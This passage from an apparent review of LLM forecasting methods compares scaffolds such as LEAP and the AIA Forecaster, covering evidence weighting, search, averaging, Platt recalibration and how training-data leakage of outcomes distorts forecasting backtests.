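Here *ℓᵢ* is the logarithm of item *i*'s likelihood ratio, *wᵢ* is a weight for the type of evidence, and *η* sets the overall strength of the evidence, normally 1. A label of strong support means the item has an 85% chance of appearing if the option is true and a 15% chance if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 5.7. With a weight of 1, one such item moves a 20% prior to 59%, and an equally strong item against the option moves the estimate back to 20%.

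LEAP also repeats each judgment up to ten times and weakens the likelihood when the answers disagree. Since the last step is only arithmetic, anyone can remove a piece of evidence and recompute the forecast. LEAP gave Georgia, the eventual winner, an 80% chance of winning the 2026 Rugby Europe Championship, but the forecast would have been 44% without the official tournament page.

### The same evidence and the same budget

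The baseline was a single prompt in which the same model read all the evidence and gave a forecast. Both methods used the same evidence, so differences in search can't explain the results. LEAP picked the right option more often with all five models tested, by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. Its Brier score was much better with Grok 4.20 Fast (0.192 against 0.297) and GPT-5.4-mini (0.210 against 0.274), and slightly better with Claude Haiku 4.5. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2, it was level or slightly worse. These Brier scores average over all the options in a question, so they aren't comparable with the scores elsewhere in this section.

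LEAP also did better than the single prompt on evidence collected by four existing agent frameworks, but the sample was small. The published accuracies are consistent with 86 questions in total, of which LEAP got 36 right and the single prompt 32.

LEAP's gain could have come from its prior or from its extra calls to the model. A further test controlled for both, using GPT-5.4-mini on 60 tasks:

| Method | Tokens per task | Brier score |
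|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5,733 | 0.269 |
| Single prompt, given LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 |
| Single prompt, given LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 11,753 | 0.250 |
| LEAP, one judgment per item | 5,869 | 0.222 |
| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 |

The prior accounts for 0.018 of the total gain of 0.063, and averaging in a second answer adds almost nothing. At equal cost, LEAP still leads by 0.044. Averaging probabilities instead of multiplying likelihoods gave a score of 0.239, so the combination rule seems to matter as well. That rule needs the prior, since LEAP scored 0.281 without it, worse than the plain single prompt.

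This is the best-controlled evidence for letting a program do the updating, but it covers 60 tasks and one fairly small model. Many of the tasks aren't forecasts. In the full benchmark, 157 of 347 tasks ask about future events, and the rest are research puzzles, such as identifying a cathedral from clues about its history. The gain was about as large on the forecasting questions among the 60 (from 0.284 to 0.214).

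### Counting the same news twice

In the earlier example of a leaked report, one newspaper's story raises the forecast from 20% to 43%. A program that counts a second newspaper's copy of the story as new evidence reaches 69%, and counting a third newspaper's copy raises it to 87%. If 43% is right, answering 69% adds 0.07 to the expected Brier score and answering 87% adds 0.20.

The error is in the second likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule needs the probability of the second article given that the first has already appeared:

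P(second article | event, first article) ÷ P(second article | no event, first article)

If the second newspaper copies whatever the first prints, both probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 43%. If its reporters confirmed the leak with their own source, the ratio is above 1, and the forecast should rise by an amount that depends on how independent that source is.

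LEAP is especially prone to counting repeated reports as separate evidence because its model reads each article alone and can't compare it with the others. The model therefore also names the source behind each item, and the program keeps only one item per source. On the 60 tasks, this reduced the average number of items from 5.1 to 4.4 and improved the Brier score from 0.230 to 0.206. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.158 to 0.088, as you'd expect if repeated reports had been making the forecasts too confident. Keeping one item per website removed more evidence and gave a Brier score of 0.214.

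Grouping evidence by source doesn't catch all double counting. Two analysts may separately downgrade a company because of the same earnings report, and their notes would count as two sources. The program also compares items only with each other, not with the prior. In a worked example from *LEAP* about Apple's daily high, the prior is centred on $250.74. The previous day's high, also $250.74, then enters again as evidence and gets 21% of the total weight. Counting it twice barely moved the central estimate, but it reduced the standard deviation from about $6.40 to $5.70. AuditForecast's scope check is meant to prevent this, but it didn't always work.

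BLF's model sees all its evidence together, so it can notice that two articles share a source. Nothing forces it to do so.

### Why asking for Bayesian reasoning fails

Schoenegger and colleagues found that a prompt telling models to state a prior and update on each piece of information worsened the Brier score by 0.030. But BLF and LEAP use similar ideas and seem to benefit from them. Several explanations are possible, and the evidence for them is mixed.

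Unlike BLF, Schoenegger's models had no news to update on. This matters, because BLF lost 8.4 points on market questions without web search. But Metaculus gave its models news when it searched for better prompts, and prompts with "Bayesian" in their names still tended to do badly. That is a casual observation, but it suggests that missing information is only part of the explanation.

A second possibility is that models judge evidence well but do the arithmetic badly. LEAP's results support this, since its program did better than a model that read the same evidence and answered directly. Murphy's explicit version is evidence against it, because a program did the arithmetic there too and the forecasts got worse. The two results are compatible if the baselines differed in quality. LEAP's baseline read the evidence once, while Murphy's revised its forecast throughout its research. A program may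 therefore be more accurate than a quick reading but less accurate than a careful one. LEAP also had protections against repeated sources and unstable judgments.

The starting probability matters in every system where it has been tested. LEAP fails without a prior, and most of AuditForecast's gain came from its base probability. Schoenegger's Bayesian prompt also asked for a prior, but the model had to produce it from memory in the same response as the updates. LEAP sometimes relies on memory too, so that can't fully explain the difference in results. But LEAP asks for the prior in a separate call, which keeps the evidence from influencing it.

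The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts of any prompt, but excessive boldness explains less than this might suggest. LEAP has several rules that make its forecasts less extreme, yet doubling the strength of all its evidence worsened its Brier score only from 0.206 to 0.214. Bold updates do little harm when most go in the right direction, and a model with no new evidence has no good way to choose the direction.

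The models also differ by about two years of progress, and none of these experiments can separate the effect of that progress from the effect of the scaffold. Separating them would require testing the Bayesian prompt, a running belief state and LEAP's fixed rule on one current model, with the same questions and evidence.

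## Searching, averaging and recalibrating

Most scaffolds that use a superforecaster routine also search for news, run the model several times and adjust the final probability with a formula. When a developer compares such a system with a plain prompt, any improvement may come from these parts rather than from the routine.

The AIA Forecaster, from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater, has ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, research the question separately and each give a probability. A supervising model then investigates the points on which they disagree, and a formula pushes the result away from 50%. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) measured what each of these steps adds, mostly on 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024.

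### Searching once or step by step

In a single-round search, the model writes a few queries, the code runs them all, and the model forecasts from the results. In agentic search, the model reads the results of one query before it chooses the next, and it decides when to stop. For example, if the question is about a treaty and the model finds that a foreign minister has just resigned, it can look up the successor's views on the treaty, even though it couldn't have named the successor in a query written in advance.

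Alur and colleagues tried both methods with two unnamed commercial search providers. They left out the supervisor and the final formula.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Provider B, one round of three queries | 0.1217 |
| Provider B, agentic | 0.1182 |
| Provider A, one round of three queries | 0.1174 |
| Provider A, agentic | 0.1140 |

Agentic search improved the score by 0.0034 with either provider, and provider A beat provider B by about 0.004 with either method, so the choice of provider mattered slightly more than letting the model direct the search. Part of provider A's lead may come from Bridgewater's own collection of news, which the best version could also search. None of these scores has a confidence interval. In Murphy's test of BLF, the system with a running belief state, however, running five searches at once did slightly better on market questions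 than searching step by step.

The total gain from search, 0.009, is modest partly because about 85% of the 498 questions are dataset questions, on which news often helps little. Search helped much more on the 76 market questions:

| | No search | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| No market price in the prompt | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096. Alur and colleagues argue that a price already reflects the news, which would help explain why earlier studies found little benefit from search. Their figures only weakly support this, since search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it. ForecastBench's prices are ten days old at the deadline, so the searches may have found newer information. The searches may also have found the answers, because these questions had already resolved.

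### Leaked results and a live test

To estimate how often that happened, Alur and colleagues had a model check 4,411 search results for information from after the forecast date, and it flagged 236. They then checked 502 results by hand, found many false alarms and some missed leaks, and estimated that 1.65% of all results contained later information.

That estimate is probably too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample had too few unflagged results, where the missed leaks are. In the sample, 9 of the 421 unflagged results were leaks. If the same share of all 4,175 unflagged results were leaks, leaks would make up about 3% of the full set.

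Leaks seem to have had little effect on accuracy. When Alur and colleagues replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five leak flags, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. But this check misses any leaks the model didn't flag.

A live test avoids the problem. On seven nights in August 2025, the team ran the system on 250 open prediction markets, with and without search, and did not give it the market prices. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111. Sixty-four markets are too few to show that the system beat the price, but the effect of search is too large to be noise.

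The size of that effect is somewhat misleading, though. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the version without search must have been confidently wrong on many questions. Its knowledge was more than a year out of date, and its forecasts didn't account for that. The version with search beat always answering 50% by 0.15, compared with 0.26 over the version without search.

### Choosing a search provider

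Metaculus has compared search providers in live tournaments by giving its in-house bots different search tools. *Does Your Bot's Search Provider Matter?* (2026) covers three seasons in 2025. Metaculus reports that no provider had a statistically significant advantage and that the best-scoring provider changed from season to season. In the first season, a bot using AskNews, the news service behind most of the in-house bots, did better than those using Exa or Perplexity, but not significantly.

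The pattern continued in spring 2026, when eleven bots ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. Perplexity's Sonar Pro averaged 3.5 peer points per question (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 9.0), and AskNews averaged 3.2. But Metaculus reports that three setups, two from Exa and one from Google, did worse, with intervals entirely below AskNews's.

More surprisingly, the interval for a bot with no research overlapped with AskNews's. In a season of about 300 questions, it was hard to detect even the benefit of having any news with this model, so a difference between two good providers would be too small to detect. The 0.004 advantage that Alur and colleagues measured for provider A could be real and still go undetected in a tournament.

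### Why averaging helps

A model gives somewhat different answers each time it forecasts a question, because it samples its words at random and may find different articles. Let *m* be its average answer over many runs, *s* the standard deviation of those answers and *o* the outcome. The expected Brier score of one run is

(*m* − *o*)² + *s*²

and the expected score of the average of *K* independent runs is

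(*m* − *o*)² + *s*²/*K*

Averaging reduces only the random part of the error. On the WorldAtlas question, BLF's five runs had a standard deviation of 20 points, so the variance *s*² was about 0.04. Averaging five such runs reduces the expected score by 0.04 − 0.008 = 0.032. But averaging doesn't correct an error the runs share, and most of the runs on that question missed the same fact.

The AIA Forecaster scored 0.1182 with a single run and 0.1140 with the mean of ten. Using the median instead, or dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, changed the score by no more than 0.0002. The gain of 0.0042 from averaging implies a typical *s* of about 7 points. At that level of noise, five runs would gain about 0.0037 and an unlimited number only 0.0047. In simulations that drew from 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 harder questions, the score likewise improved sharply up to five runs and only a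 little more by fifteen.

Yuan and colleagues' gain from ten runs was larger, at 0.010, which suggests that their forecaster's answers varied more.

Combining different models can also reduce errors that repeated runs of one model share, because different models make different mistakes. In spring 2026, Metaculus's best bot alone trailed the team of professionals by 4.5 head-to-head points per question, while teams of two to ten top bots trailed by about 2. Larger teams did worse because the added bots were weaker, and their errors outweighed the benefit of more opinions. The comparisons used 99 questions, too few to identify the best team size.

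### The supervising model

Instead of averaging, a developer can give all ten forecasts to a model and let it write the final one. Alur and colleagues tried three versions:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searches for more information first | 0.1125 |

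Picking the best forecast barely improved on a single run, and Schoenegger and colleagues' propose-evaluate-select prompt had similarly failed. The model that wrote its own forecast did worse than the simple mean because, according to the researchers, it gave too much weight to outliers.

The AIA Forecaster uses the version that searches. The supervisor reads the ten explanations and lists where they disagree, for example about the base rate. It then writes search queries to settle those points and gives a new forecast with a confidence level. The code uses the new forecast only if the confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. Reber and colleagues' work on cruxes suggests a similar design.

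The supervisor's lead over the simple mean is only 0.0015, and the two scores come from separate experiments. The score for a single run was 0.1199 in one experiment and 0.1182 in the other, a difference of 0.0017, so the supervisor's lead could easily be noise. Murphy tried a similar method with BLF, and it did worse than a simple mean in preliminary tests, though *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* gives no figures for them.

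### Recalibrating with Platt scaling

When a model's probabilities are consistently too timid or too bold, a formula can correct them without any new research. The most common method is Platt scaling:

log(*p̂* / (1 − *p̂*)) = *a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

Here *p* is the model's probability and *p̂* is the corrected one. A value of *a* above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call extremising, and a value below 1 pulls them towards 50%. A negative *b* moves every forecast towards No.

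With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, the log-odds of a 0.70 forecast rise from log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847 to 1.271, which is a probability of 0.78. This improves the expected Brier score only if events that the model puts at 70% happen more than 74% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A negative *b* can reproduce the drift towards No that may explain part of the gain from the base-rate prompt. With *a* = 1, a *b* of −0.1 turns 45% into 42.5%.

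Developers usually find *a* and *b* with a logistic regression on past forecasts and their outcomes. When *a* is positive, the formula keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), recalibration improved the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077–0.102 and those of three trained models by only 0.001–0.007. It barely changed how well any of them ranked the cases.

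Alur and colleagues think that language models hedge too much. In one of their examples, o3 estimated a chance of more than 99% that a swimming record would not be broken that week, then answered 97% to allow for unknowns. They set *a* in the formula to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid tuning it on their test questions. This improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting the formula to an older set of questions gave 0.1104, so the gain depends a good deal on the source of the parameter values.

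Metaculus measured a larger improvement from applying Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from its first two tournaments of 2025. The Brier score improved by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both improvements were statistically significant. The bots ranged from very good to poor, and recalibration helps badly calibrated forecasts most.

But the right correction varies between models, sometimes even in direction. Yuan and colleagues, some of them at the same Bridgewater lab, applied *a* = √3 to their GPT-5.1 forecaster, and its score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that models' stated probabilities were overconfident, which would need an *a* below 1 to correct. Murphy found no significant gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro and small gains with Kimi K2.5, which were larger when the model hadn't seen a market price.

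Extremising is also riskier under logarithmic scoring. With *a* = √3, the 97% forecast that the swimming record will survive becomes 99.8%. If the record survives, the Brier score improves by less than 0.001, but if it falls, the log score drops from −3.5 to −6.0. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, and in its spring 2026 survey, bots that extremised tended to score lower, though the link was not significant.

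### The full system's results

The full AIA Forecaster scored about as well as superforecasters in backtests, and its results against market prices in the live test were similar.

| Test | Forecasts | AIA Forecaster | Superforecasters | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2024 | 498 | 0.108 | 0.111 | – |
| Market questions from that set | 76 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.110 | 0.115 | – |
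| Heavily traded markets, spring 2025 | 1,610 | 0.126 | – | 0.111 |
| Live markets, August 2025 | 64 | 0.100 | – | 0.111 |

None of the differences from the superforecasters is statistically significant. The superforecasters' 0.111 is higher than the 0.096 that ForecastBench reported because Alur and colleagues weight every question equally, while ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight as groups. Under ForecastBench's weighting, the July 2024 scores would be about 0.094 for the system and 0.096 for the superforecasters.

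The 1,610 forecasts cover 322 markets, with five forecast dates each. On this set the market price beat the system, but an average of the two that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106. The system's forecasts therefore seem to have contained some information that was not in the price.

Averaging and recalibration account for almost three-quarters of the system's advantage over a plain model on the July 2024 questions. OpenAI's o3 alone scored 0.1221 and the full system scored 0.1076, an improvement of 0.0145. Averaging contributed 0.0042 of that and recalibration 0.0064. Without recalibration, the system would have scored 0.114, slightly behind the superforecasters. Recalibrating the superforecasters' answers too did not put them ahead, even with the value of *a* that suited them best.

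### How these gains compare with the routines

The table sets these gains beside those from three superforecaster routines. A positive number means a better Brier score.

| What changed | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic search instead of none | Alur and colleagues, 498 questions | 0.009 |
| Ten runs instead of one | Alur and colleagues, 498 questions | 0.004 |
| Recalibration with *a* = √3 | Alur and colleagues, 498 questions | 0.006 |
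| Ten runs instead of one | Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | 0.010 |
| Recalibration with *a* = √3 | Yuan and colleagues, 1,587 questions | −0.003 |
| Recalibration | Metaculus, binary questions in 2025 | 0.016 |
| Base-rate prompt | Schoenegger and colleagues, 100 questions | 0.011 |
| AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 | Cao and colleagues, 562 Polymarket questions | 0.011 |
| Research sub-questions | Bosse and colleagues, 500 questions | 0.009 |

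The gains are similar in size, but they can't safely be ranked because the questions and models differ. Schoenegger's models had no access to news and scored about 0.216, so a gain of 0.011 is a 5% improvement. AuditForecast gained the same amount from a baseline of 0.134, an 8% improvement.

BLF allows a fairer comparison because Murphy tested several of its parts on the same 400 cases. In the April version, the belief state added 3.0 Brier Index points, less than web search but more than the 1.2 from averaging five runs. Murphy's revised paper repeats the test with three models. The belief state added 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, but with GPT-5.4 the score fell by 0.4, which was not a significant difference.

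The gains also overlap, so adding them up would overstate the benefit of using all the methods together. On market questions, the belief state reduced the typical standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from 9.4 points to 3.0. By the formula for averaging, this reduction alone would improve a single run's Brier score by about 0.008, but the average of five runs by only 0.0016. A routine that looks much better than a single run of the plain prompt may therefore lose much of its advantage when both are averaged over five runs.

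## Answers the model remembers from training

The training data of a model that finished training in 2025 covers most of the notable events of 2023. If a backtest includes the question of whether any country will join NATO in 2023, the model can answer correctly from memory. Any article that mentions Finland's membership reveals the answer, even if the question itself was not in the training data.

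Memory can also improve a forecast even when the model doesn't remember the outcome. For a company that went bankrupt, a model that vaguely associates it with layoffs and lawsuits may put the chance of bankruptcy at 40% instead of 15%.

### Why a stated cutoff is not a safe boundary

The usual precaution is to test a model only on events after its stated training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies publish these dates to warn users that later information may be missing, and don't guarantee that the model has no later information.

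OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model responded that it had no information about any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only a week before the meeting. This isn't conclusive evidence that its training data included text from after October, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the day may have been a guess.

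Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge is most reliable up to January 2025, but its training data runs to July 2025. A developer who tested its forecasts on events after January 2025 would include six months of events that may be covered in its training data.

Testing a model to find its training cutoff doesn't fully solve the problem. For *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as mid-2024 and the model's own answer is September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, and was moderate in between. A drop therefore shows where a model's knowledge becomes thinner, which may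 be well before it ends.

The safest test uses only questions that resolved after the model's release, since a model whose weights don't change can't learn anything after that date. But a new model has almost no such questions to be tested on.

### Telling the model to forget

Many researchers have tried to get around this shortage by telling the model to use only what was known before some earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of the questions, 201 resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model could have seen the answers. The other 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff. The models answered each question with and without an instruction to use only information from before 1 January 2023, and with and without step-by-step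 reasoning.

If the instruction worked, a model would do equally well on both groups. Without it, the average Brier score was 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. The remaining 52% is the "52% performance gap" in the paper's abstract, which is easy to misread as a 52% difference between Brier scores. It was about 0.07 in Brier score, several times larger than most of the gains from scaffolds.

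The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. This is a problem for forecasting backtests, which rely heavily on political questions.

Human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both groups of questions (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the older questions were not easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff and after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two were about equally good on questions that neither could have seen.

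The sorting of questions wasn't perfect. One question in the "unknown" group asks whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. They did, so the outcome came before the January 2025 cutoff of the Gemini model that answered it. Mistakes like this would, if anything, make the measured gap too small.

### Reasoning that looks clean

A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it remembered the answer. When models were given the instruction and reasoned step by step, more than 98% of their explanations made no explicit reference to later events, yet the gap remained. The gap was larger for the three models trained to reason at length (0.097) than for the other six (0.067), although the reasoning models' explanations referred to later events slightly less often.

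Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a rough starting point might be 10–20% and then answered 4%. It may have adjusted a base rate, as a careful person who also answered 4% might have done, but a single explanation isn't enough to tell whether it did that or recalled the outcome. Recall is more obvious in the NATO question, where Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the parliaments that had ratified the new membership and answered 100%, despite the instruction.

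A different instruction can help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions where later knowledge affects the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that it is 2019 should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020. An answer of 2021 means it used information about the pandemic. The table shows how often models gave the right answer for the pretended date. The last column gives the results when models first restated their cutoff and then briefly recalled relevant facts with their years.

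| Model | Instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With restating and recalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Even the better prompt failed on 30–41% of the questions. Reasoning step by step halved GPT-4o's success rate, and Asai and colleagues suspect that it led the model to bring up later events. But it raised Llama's success rate from 72% to 82% when the question was whether a named historical event had ever occurred. Forecasting questions are more like questions that test knowledge indirectly. *ViAdminShift* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which instructions suppressed such indirect knowledge only about 19% of the time.

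### Tracing leaks through a written explanation

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to find out which parts of an explanation use information from after the forecast date and how much those parts matter. A language model splits the explanation into separately checkable claims and sorts them into nine classes. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of Supreme Court justices, automatically pass, while claims that state the outcome or its consequences count as leaks. Claims in the other classes, such as measurements, events and published reports, need a date.

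A second model judges whether the date the explanation gives for a claim is plausible. If it isn't, the system searches the web for the earliest reliable source. The system treats a vague date as the latest day it could mean, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. A claim is a leak if it became public after the forecast date.

To measure influence, the system gives the forecasting model different subsets of the claims and scores its prediction with each one. A claim's Shapley value is the average improvement from adding it, over every possible order of the claims. Suppose a prediction scores 0 with no claims, 0.2 with only a safe claim, 0.6 with only a leaked one, and 0.7 with both. The leaked claim adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is 0.55. The safe claim's value is 0.15. The leaked claim then accounts for 0.55/0.70, or 79%, of the total influence.

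One test question, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018, asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's explanation contained seven claims. Three described events in August. Three described a settlement with the US securities regulator, which the model also dated to August, but the search found that it came on 29 September. The seventh gave the $20 million fine, which answered the question. Leaked claims, meaning those that used information from after the forecast date, had 46% of the influence on the forecast.

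### What TimeSPEC cost

Zhang and colleagues also built a scaffold, TimeSPEC, that tries to prevent these leaks during forecasting:

1. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and drafts a forecast with a list of evidence.
2. A supervising model splits the draft into claims, dates them and rejects the leaks.
3. If it finds any, the forecasting model runs new searches and writes another draft, which the supervisor checks in the same way.
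4. A final call to the model receives only the question and the approved claims, and makes the forecast.

They tested it with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, on three tasks. The stock task was to rank five companies by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before Covid. The salary task was to estimate basketball players' new contracts, and the legal task was to predict US court decisions. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Ranking stocks at random would score about 0.5, and always answering 50% on the legal cases would score 0.75.

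| Task | Date instruction only | Claim checks, no search | TimeSPEC | Influence of leaked claims, instruction only | Influence of leaked claims, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.704 | 0.602 | 0.613 | 26.0% | 12.2% |
| Salaries | 0.635 | 0.555 | 0.695 | 58.5% | 12.8% |
| Legal cases | 0.815 | 0.813 | 0.818 | 11.7% | 5.9% |

TimeSPEC did worse than the instruction-only version by 0.091 on stocks, better by 0.060 on salaries and about the same on legal cases. But TimeSPEC also adds search, so the results without search are a better guide to the value of the remembered claims. Without search, TimeSPEC did worse by 0.102 on stocks, 0.080 on salaries and 0.002 on legal cases. This order makes sense because nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen which stocks would do well in the pandemic, while past court decisions are a good guide to new ones.

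Zhang and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy had come from leaked answers. Two of their examples suggest that this is only partly right. In one, the basketball player Kevin Durant signed for about $41.1 million a year in June 2019. Given only the date instruction, the model remembered the contract and answered $41.0 million. Its explanation also included the legitimate fact that the maximum salary for a player of his experience was about $39.9 million. TimeSPEC answered $29.5 million. A forecast of $39.9 million would have been within 3% of the actual salary, so in this case TimeSPEC removed legitimate evidence along with the leaked answer.

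The other example suggests that the model's memory still affects some forecasts. The model had to rank five healthcare stocks, including the vaccine maker Moderna, whose shares rose the most during the pandemic. TimeSPEC's final explanation contained no leaked claims, but it still put Moderna first, citing the share price's recovery in 2019. That could be luck or decent analysis, but the model making the final forecast still remembers the pandemic, and only a prompt tells it to rely on the approved claims. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows that such instructions are weak.

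The leakage measure has the same weakness, because it counts only what the model writes down. On 1,942 yes-or-no questions that had resolved before the models' cutoffs, leaked claims had 1.0% of the influence for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.2% for Qwen. Removing them changed the Brier score by at most 0.006. Either the models remembered very little about these questions, or their memories affected the forecasts without appearing in the explanations. Li and colleagues' clean explanations make the second possibility quite plausible.

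### Measuring leakage from the scores

The standard check for remembered answers ignores the model's explanation and compares its scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Auditors take better scores on the earlier questions as a sign of memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, then compared the earlier half with the later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd forecast, although they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. They did better because their knowledge was more relevant to events shortly after their cutoffs than to events a year later.

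Scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from memory of the answers. If a model's average Brier score on old questions is 0.15, its score without remembered answers could, without further assumptions, be anything from 0.15 to 1. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to narrow this range.

One way to detect leakage is to compare a model's accuracy on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. The benefit of background knowledge should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there is evidence of leakage. This comparison measures leakage only for questions that resolved close to the cutoff.

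The other way uses a control model that can't have seen any of the answers but whose accuracy otherwise changes with time in the same way. Suppose the suspect model scores 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.16 and 0.19. The suspect worsened by 0.08 and the control by 0.03, so the estimated leakage is 0.05. The adjusted score adds this back:

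adjusted Brier score = measured Brier score + estimated leakage = 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17

Good controls are hard to find, and the choice of control affects the estimated leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimate for one model rose to 0.055, while the estimate with a better-matched control was not significant.

They also explain why a faint memory can distort a backtest. Suppose that memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the honest probability to the actual outcome. The remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the honest error, so the Brier score falls by

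honest Brier score × *w*(2 − *w*)

If a model that doesn't remember the outcome forecasts 40% and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, lowers the score to 0.09. This is 75% of the improvement that perfect recall would give. Memory improves the score most on questions where the model would otherwise have been badly wrong.

### Planting leaks to test the method

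To check whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the same Qwen model on 95 million tokens. The training text for both copies included news-style documents on 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Each question was randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The copy trained on the outcomes scored no better on questions with no documents (a difference of −0.003). Its advantage grew with every increase in the number of documents, reaching 0.063 at 64. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest.

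The cutoff method measured a jump of 0.052 in the copy with leaks and 0.012 in the other, but the true average benefit per question was only 0.024. About 83% of the planted outcomes were No, so the copy with leaks learned to lean towards No. This worsened its forecasts on later questions and inflated the jump, so adding the whole jump to a score would have overcorrected. Zhang and Stadie recommend adjusting a score only when the leakage estimate covers all the old questions, and otherwise reporting the jump separately.

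They then audited commercial models, and none of four leading ones showed a significant jump at its own cutoff compared with control models. A separate comparison of GPT-5.5 with live forecasts from earlier GPT-5 models found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), though only 60 questions came from before that date. The method also found jumps on programming problems at the cutoffs of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where other researchers had already documented contamination.

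The mostly negative results don't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, whose older questions had resolved well before most of the models' cutoffs. An outcome from the last few weeks before a cutoff appears in far fewer articles than one from a year earlier, so leakage can be small near the cutoff even when it is large on older questions.

The audit's imprecision is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to check a scaffold. In the forecasting tests, the smallest leakage it could reliably detect was between 0.046 and 0.11, depending on the model, while the gains from base rates, sub-questions, averaging and recalibration are mostly around 0.01. A backtest can therefore pass the audit with enough leakage to account for a scaffold's entire gain.

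### How a scaffold can improve recall

Comparing a scaffold with a plain prompt on the same model controls for memory only if both prompts lead the model to recall the same amount of its training data. There is good evidence that models recall more when they write more.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The best models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered immediately. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly accessible.

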